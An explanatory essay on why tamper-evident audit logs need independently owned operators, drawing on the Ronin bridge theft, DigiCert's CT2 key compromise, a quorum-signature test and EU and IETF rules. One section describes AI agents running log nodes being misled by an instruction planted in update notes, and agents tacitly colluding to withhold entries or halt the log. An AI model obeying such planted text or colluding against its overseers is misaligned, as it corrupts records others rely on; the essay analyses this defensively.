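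### Five keys out of nine

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis created for its online game, Axie Infinity. Users moved money between Ronin and Ethereum through a bridge, which paid out a withdrawal when five of nine validators signed it. In March 2022, an attacker obtained five signing keys and forged two withdrawals, taking 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022).

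Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's account of the theft, the attacker targeted one employee with deceptive messages. The attacker then used that employee's access to enter the company's systems and reach all four validators.

The fifth validator belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Sky Mavis asked the DAO to help distribute free transactions, and the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Three months later, the attacker used it to get the fifth signature through a Sky Mavis server.

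These two links made a successful attack much more likely. If each operator has the assumed 2% chance of being broken into in a year, an attacker would have about a 4 in 10 million chance of getting five of nine independent validators in that year. With four of the nine at Sky Mavis, the chance is about 2 in 1,000, because an attacker who has broken into Sky Mavis needs only one more. The forgotten permission raises it to 2%, because breaking into Sky Mavis is then enough.

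After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine, as Fortune (2022) reported. It had chosen five because some validators fell behind the chain or got stuck while catching up. With a threshold of eight, two such validators can stop all withdrawals, and Sky Mavis can do so alone if it still runs four. The company also replaced its own validators, moved them to separate infrastructure, and planned to have 21 validators within three months.

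In an update two days after discovering the theft, Ronin named the small number of validators as the root cause, but that explanation seems incomplete. If the same company had run 11 of 21 validators, one break-in could still have supplied a majority of the signatures. The number of separate owners and the permission that connected two of them mattered more.

An audit log could have the same weakness. If N6's server fails for a week, N6's owner might let N5's staff sign on N6's behalf and forget to end the arrangement. The members should record any such permission in the log with an expiry date, after which the other nodes reject signatures made under it.

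Sky Mavis took six days to notice the theft because it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. It found out when a user tried and failed to withdraw 5,000 ether. A forged log entry might stay hidden for much longer, because changing 48,000 euros to 4,800 in a record leaves nobody short of money.

### A stolen key at DigiCert

A break-in at a Certificate Transparency log in 2020 did far less damage. DigiCert, which issues website certificates, ran several of these public certificate logs. On 2 May, attackers got access to the signing key of one of them, CT2. DigiCert announced this the next day in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020).

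The attackers had exploited a flaw in Salt, a program that administrators use to configure many servers at once. Others used the same flaw in widespread attacks on unrelated organisations. SecurityWeek reported that the intruders at one of them were trying to mine cryptocurrency. If three of the seven log members had managed their servers with Salt, all three might have lost their keys in the same week.

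A thief with CT2's key could have signed a promise to log a fraudulent certificate without the certificate ever appearing in the log. Rowley thought the attackers had not realised what they had. DigiCert was also better prepared than Sky Mavis. According to DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020), the company's three other logs ran on completely separate infrastructure and were unaffected.

Even an attacker who understood the key's value would have needed more than the key. The security writer Hanno Böck explains that Chrome accepted a certificate only with promises from two different logs, so one promise always had to come from an unaffected log. Under the rule in *Aligning the [EV/]CT Plan with Chrome's Implementation*, one promise had to come from a Google log and another from a log outside Google. The thief would therefore have had to break into Google too, or submit the fraudulent certificate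 to a Google log, where the website's owner could have found it.

The security company Hardenize reports that Chrome stopped giving Google's logs a special role for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. Chrome's current policy requires promises from at least two different operators. Apple has had a similar rule since April 2021, which requires at least three promises from two operators for certificates that last more than six months.

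These rules count organisations as well as signatures. Chrome would reject a certificate whose only promises came from DigiCert's four logs. If Ronin had required signatures from five different operators, the four keys from Sky Mavis would have counted as one, and the attacker would have had two of the five.

The rule does not cover everything operators can share. Hardenize points out that most certificate logs run the same code, so one serious flaw could expose several of them. A certificate issuer could also collude with two log operators, or a government could compel operators in the same country to cooperate.

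The protection also weakens if browsers are slow to stop trusting a stolen key. Chrome kept accepting promises from CT2 dated up to 00:00 UTC on 4 May. In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (2020), Corey Bonnell pointed out that this was about 24 hours after the break-in. Whoever holds the key can write any date into a promise, so an earlier cut-off would not have fully solved the problem, and Chrome still depended on the second operator.

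*Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* includes a scenario in which even two operators are not enough:

1. Log A has already closed because someone stole its key.
2. Log B, which a different operator runs, announces that it will close.
3. Just before it does, an attacker submits a fraudulent certificate to B and receives a promise.
4. B closes before publishing the certificate, and the attacker adds a backdated promise made with A's key.

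Chrome would then see promises from two operators for a certificate that neither log had published, even though the second operator is honest and merely shut down before publishing it. In the invoice log, a departing member should likewise stop signing new entries well before it leaves, so that others can check that the last entries it signed are in the log.

### Three keys in a test

Designers often test a signature threshold by checking whether the software rejects a decision that has too few signatures. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) tests a system this way. The system is used to decide what happens after an AI agent has stopped and cannot safely restart by itself. A registered person signs a decision to resume, refuse or recalibrate, and important decisions need signatures from at least k of n people.

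The test used three registered keys under the names Alice, Bob and Carol, and ran seven cases 1,000 times each. In three cases enough people signed, and in two too few did. In the other two, an attacker with Alice's key either forged Bob's signature or submitted Alice's twice. The software gave the expected answer all 7,000 times, accepting the decision in the first three cases and rejecting it in the other four.

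This is good evidence that the software counts signatures correctly, which any quorum needs, but the attacker never had enough keys to reach the threshold. If a thief had stolen both Alice's and Bob's keys when the threshold was two, the software would have received two valid signatures, the same input it correctly accepted in all 1,000 trials where both people signed. A program that checks only signatures cannot distinguish the theft from the case where Alice and Bob both signed, just as an auditor who has only the company's log cannot distinguish Zhao's honest day from the dishonest one.

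Fernandez acknowledges part of this limit by excluding stolen keys from the threat model, and proposes signatures from several people as one remedy. That works if stealing the second key takes a second break-in. Fernandez also states that an attacker's effort grows in proportion to k, which would be true if every key took the same effort to steal. At Ronin, one break-in yielded four keys, and the fifth took almost no extra effort.

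Testing independence would require hiring people to break in. They could start with one N3 employee's account and see how many other nodes' keys they could reach. Such a test at Sky Mavis might have reached the four validators' keys and found the forgotten permission.

### Nodes run by copies of one AI model

The members of a log might also let AI agents maintain their servers. If the agents at N1, N2 and N3 all use the same model, a malicious instruction in the release notes for a software update might mislead all three. This could happen even if the servers' owners are honest and have no contact with one another.

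*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report that Australia's Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes a similar problem in markets, where shopping agents all respond to one seller's small price cut by switching to that seller. The seller then raises its price, and they all leave together. As a precedent, the report cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading that did not use language models contributed to a temporary loss of about a trillion dollars in US share values.

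In another of its hypothetical examples, the agents of competing sellers each work out that price cuts don't pay, and all settle on high prices without exchanging messages. Agents at three logging nodes might likewise each decide to withhold an entry that looks harmful. They could halt the log this way without agreeing on a plan, but to fork it they would also have to sign matching false versions.

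None of these examples involves logging nodes, and the report does not measure how often copies of a model make the same mistake. Until someone measures this, it seems prudent to count all nodes maintained by the same model as a single node. By the rule above, seven nodes would then need agents based on at least four models, and even these models might share weaknesses if their training data were similar.

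A simpler precaution is to give the agents no access to the signing keys, since a replica can check entries without a language model. The market report also recommends mandatory delays, so that people have time to react before agents act together. The log's members could similarly agree to install an update on no more than two nodes in the same week. If the update were malicious, the other five nodes could still form a quorum.

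### Rivals, deposits and liability

Running operators on different hosts and software protects against accidents and break-ins, but it does not stop their owners from agreeing to lie. Consortia can make that harder by choosing competitors as members. An accounting firm that discovers a rival has signed two conflicting versions of the same entry can gain customers by exposing the rival. But competitors sometimes share an interest in hiding something. If the log contained evidence that an entire industry had overcharged the tax office, all of its members might want the evidence to disappear. Competitors also have more to gain from reading one another's entries, so encryption matters more in a log that they share.

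Another approach is to have each operator put down a deposit, which it forfeits if someone proves that it signed two conflicting versions. With a quorum of five out of seven, a fork needs at least three guilty nodes. If each has deposited D euros and the probability that somebody finds and proves the fork is p, they can expect to lose 3pD. This exceeds their gain G if

$$D > \frac{G}{3p}$$

To make hiding the 48,000 euros unprofitable, each operator must deposit more than 32,000 euros if the chance of discovery is one half, and more than 160,000 if it is one tenth. A single fork could also hide a whole year's payments, which would require much larger deposits. It may be cheaper to raise the chance of discovery by paying someone to compare checkpoints every day.

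Deposits are useful only against misconduct that leaves proof. Sheng and colleagues found that some replication protocols identify at least three culprits after a fork, while others may identify none. Nobody can prove that N5 copied the log for a competitor, or that it withheld an entry deliberately rather than because of a broken disk. The logging nodes' deposits also don't discourage the company from leaving a payment out of the log, because the omission leaves no contradictory signatures.

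Deposits do not deter thieves, who have none at stake. If Ronin's validators had put down deposits, Sky Mavis and the Axie DAO would have lost theirs for signatures the attacker made. That risk would still have given both a reason to guard their keys and withdraw old permissions.

Legal liability can also cover carelessness, which a deposit contract may not be able to assess. A supply contract could make a node's owner pay for damage caused by leaving a known security flaw open or letting someone else use the node's key. How much anyone can recover depends on who can pay. The FBI attributed the Ronin theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea, and a civil claim against them would probably be worthless. Sky Mavis promised to reimburse its users from its own funds and a 150 million dollar investment round. A volunteer who runs a witness could not do that, and might quit if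 the role carried such a risk. Money can replace stolen ether, but the tax office could not use it to recover the original contents of entry 412.

### Does any rule require independent operators?

The EU AI Act will require many AI systems to have logs, but it leaves those logs largely with the companies they may incriminate. Article 12 requires automatic recording in high-risk systems, and Article 26(6) requires organisations that use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Neither article requires an outside party to hold a copy or a checkpoint.

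Legislators have postponed these duties. Zhao's December 2027 date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the August 2028 date applies to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk, so the two articles may never apply to the company in the example.

The EU also has rules for "qualified electronic ledgers", which it added in 2024 to eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification and trust services. Courts presume that the records in such a ledger are intact and in the right order. The ledger must make later changes immediately detectable, and it must be run by one or more qualified trust service providers, which are companies supervised by a national authority. If a qualified provider breaches its duties and causes damage, the law presumes intent or negligence unless the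 provider proves otherwise. This liability is much clearer than what most log operators face.

But the regulation requires only one provider. If the invoice company bribed that provider to alter entry 412, the court would presume the false entry to be intact, which would put the tax office at a disadvantage. The presumption also does not cover whether an entry was true when it was recorded, or whether the company left out another payment. A consortium could ask several providers to run the ledger together, which the regulation allows.

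Draft technical standards focus more on the recorder, but mostly on separating it from the agent. Surapani and colleagues report that a centre at the US standards institute NIST has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. The company could meet that requirement by running the recorder on another of its own servers, but it could still alter the log.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, defines trust levels from L0 to L4 according to how well others can verify the agent's identity. At L0 and L1, the agent may write its own log. From L2 upwards, a separate component "should" write it, which in IETF usage is a strong recommendation that implementers may ignore if they have a good reason.

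Sharif counts a gateway or a helper process beside the agent as independent, and argues that such a recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is plausible if only the agent might be dishonest. But a gateway that belongs to the invoice company has the same owner as the agent, and that owner may have an incentive to hide the payment. The draft's stricter timing rule, which requires high-risk systems to record a payment before making it, has the same gap because the company can bypass the recorder for both steps.

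The draft also contains errors. Its August 2026 version still gives that month as the start of the AI Act's logging duties. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, but ISO and IEC developed it for logging by AI systems. The standard's stated scope covers the capabilities, requirements and information model for recording events, and does not mention independent operators. A company that relies on Sharif's comparison to show compliance should check the standard itself.

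The minimum audit fields in AIMS, an IETF draft on how agents prove their identity and obtain permissions, omit an action's arguments. In April, *AI Identity* (2026) noted that the security section of an earlier version read only "TODO Security". The September version requires audit records to be tamper-evident. According to Zhao, it lets each organisation set the criteria for compliance, and no IETF draft creates a legal duty. Zhao's test for a claim of tamper-proof logs is stricter because it requires someone else to hold a checkpoint.

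Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) come closest to asking for several operators. In their IETF draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, the user, the agent and the service it calls each write their own records. For the invoice agent, the bank would keep its own record of the payment. They also advise anyone worried that a public log might be compromised to register records in several logs and check that they agree.

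The same draft lets one organisation take on several roles. It warns that a recorder on the agent's own machine may collude with the agent, and proposes either an independent recorder or registration in a public log. Public registration does not help if the recorder never registers a payment. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened or operators who collude across all the roles.

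Besides signed records, the Gradient Institute recommends a shared log in which each organisation can check that nobody else has altered the entries. The institute regards this as a foundation for investigating incidents. It does not specify how many organisations should run the log or what they may share, and its report is not binding.

So none of these laws and drafts would stop the company from running all seven nodes itself. The browser rules are stricter because browser makers can enforce them by rejecting certificates. The bank, the tax office and the company's insurer could do the same by refusing any checkpoint without signatures from five separately owned nodes. They could also ask for a confidential list of each node's administrator, host and program, and reject the arrangement if more than two nodes share any of these.
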